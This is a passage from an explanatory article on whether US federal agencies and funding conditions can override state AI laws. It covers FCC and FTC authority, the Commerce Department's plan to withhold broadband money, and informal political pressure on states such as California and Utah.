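Butler's argument needs more qualification when applied to agencies. A valid federal regulation can preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. The executive order asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC regulates communications such as telephone service and broadcasting, and it would struggle to show that Congress gave it authority over how companies test AI models. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's attempt to stop states from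 adopting their own net neutrality rules, because the agency had disclaimed the authority to regulate the subject itself.

The Federal Trade Commission has clearer authority over companies' deceptive practices, but the document it proposed in July 2026 is a policy statement, which explains how the commission reads the law. A company could cite that reading in court, but judges wouldn't have to accept it. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

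The order also directed the Commerce Department to list states with "onerous" AI laws and deny them part of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Commerce missed its March deadline for the list. A state that lost money could argue that Congress never authorized such a condition, and could cite the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 to remove a similar one. Courts are cautious about reading much into a rejected proposal, but the administration would have difficulty claiming that Congress had approved the idea.

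The threat is also weakest against California, where the administration most wants it to work. California's whole broadband allocation was about $1.9 billion, less than 1 percent of its annual state budget. West Virginia's was about $1.2 billion, more than a fifth of its annual general fund spending. A rural state with few AI laws therefore has much more reason to comply than California, whose laws developers complain about.

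Trump has also mentioned rewards. Three days after the elections, he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, but he gave no details. A state could accept federal help and repeal its own law without a ruling on preemption or a vote in Congress. The memo against Fiefia's bill in Utah had no legal force, but the bill still died. Such informal pressure works best on Republican legislators who need the president's goodwill, so it is unlikely to change the laws in California, New York or Illinois.
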